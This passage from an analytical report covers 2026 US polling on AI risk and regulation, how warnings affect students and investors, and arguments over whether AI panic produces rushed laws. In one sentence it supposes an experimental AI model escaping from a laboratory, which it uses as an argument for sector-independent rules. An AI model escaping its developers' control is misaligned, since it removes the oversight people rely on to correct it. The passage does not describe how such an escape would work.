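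Alarm had not made the public give up on acting, and the support extends to fairly specific ideas. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September held that view, including 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

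These numbers are weaker evidence of support for any particular bill. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, but all three proposals in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Navigator Research found that people put the most trust in independent experts outside government and the industry. That preference fits the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which would use independent testers, better than the SAFE AI Act, which would use government evaluators. Few respondents probably had any of these bills in mind.

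Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Earlier in the year, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The difference can't be read as a 32-point rise, because Quinnipiac asked what AI could do and YouGov asked what some technology will do. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since a person can be very concerned about something she thinks unlikely because it would be so terrible.

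Polls also cannot show what caused a change. Within a few weeks, Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts, and the attack on Hugging Face was still recent. An insider who gives up his job may also be more persuasive than an advertisement with the same words, particularly when 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac they have little or no trust in AI company leaders. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test the effect of the messenger because too few studies described who the message came from.

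### Students and investors

Huang's claim about students has some support. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of computing departments reported a fall in undergraduate enrolment, while total US college enrolment rose slightly. This suggests young people were turning away from programming, which Huang worried about in May, rather than skipping college, which he worried about in September.

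If demand for programmers keeps growing, as data from the hiring site Indeed suggested in the spring, some of those students may regret their choice. But students can also see for themselves how hard recent graduates find it to get a first job. The warnings that might put them off are mostly forecasts about work, such as Dario Amodei's that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a person can believe that without thinking AI will kill anyone.

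Optimism can also discourage students. In February 2024 Huang told a conference in Dubai that the usual advice to have children learn computer science was almost exactly the opposite of what people should do, because AI would let everyone program in ordinary language. He meant this as good news, but a teenager choosing a degree could easily draw the same conclusion from it as from Amodei's warning.

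There is little sign that warnings have scared off investors. After the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, private investment in American AI rose from about $67 billion that year to $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, though it might have risen more without the warnings. Share prices fell during the alarm of September 2026, but Anthropic went public within weeks.

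Some of the industry's critics make the opposite accusation, that talk of existential risk attracts money by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and people then worried more because companies were developing AI faster.

Huang's narrower claim, that pessimism discourages people from investing in AI safety, is the least plausible of the set. Donors who feared a catastrophe paid for much of the early safety research. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to fund protection against it.

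### Does panic lead to bad laws?

RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* argued in February 2026 that the panic "helps exactly no one" and makes it harder to craft sensible policy. Its example was the resignation letter of Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma, who warned that "the world is in peril" without saying what the peril looked like. This is a fair argument for more specific warnings, because legislators cannot write a law against an unspecified danger. The bills that risk advocates support do name particular dangers.

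During the September alarm, Michael Lind (2026) argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. The subtitle includes the warning that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". Lind is encouraged by an unlikely agreement between Trump, who wrote on 19 September that the existing justice system could deal with the "BAD" in AI, and Lina Khan. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote that AI companies are not exempt from existing law. She added that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which is not an argument against new laws.

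Lind's better argument is that AI is a tool with very different uses in medicine, commerce and national security, so a single law for all of it makes little sense. That is a good reason to let medical regulators deal with medical AI, but it does not help with an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory, because nobody has yet used that model in any sector.

The comparison with Covid can support either side. Fear in 2020 helped keep many American schools closed longer than most experts now think was wise, and children fell behind. It also led the US government to order hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved a great many lives. Fear made governments act quickly in both cases, and the results depended on what they chose to do.

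So far the alarm has not produced the rushed law that Lind feared. Nearly three months after Coxon resigned, Congress had passed nothing, and one of the three main proposals dated from July. Haste is more likely after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and many members had no time to read it. Anyone who worries about laws written in a panic therefore has a reason to want AI rules drafted and debated before a disaster.
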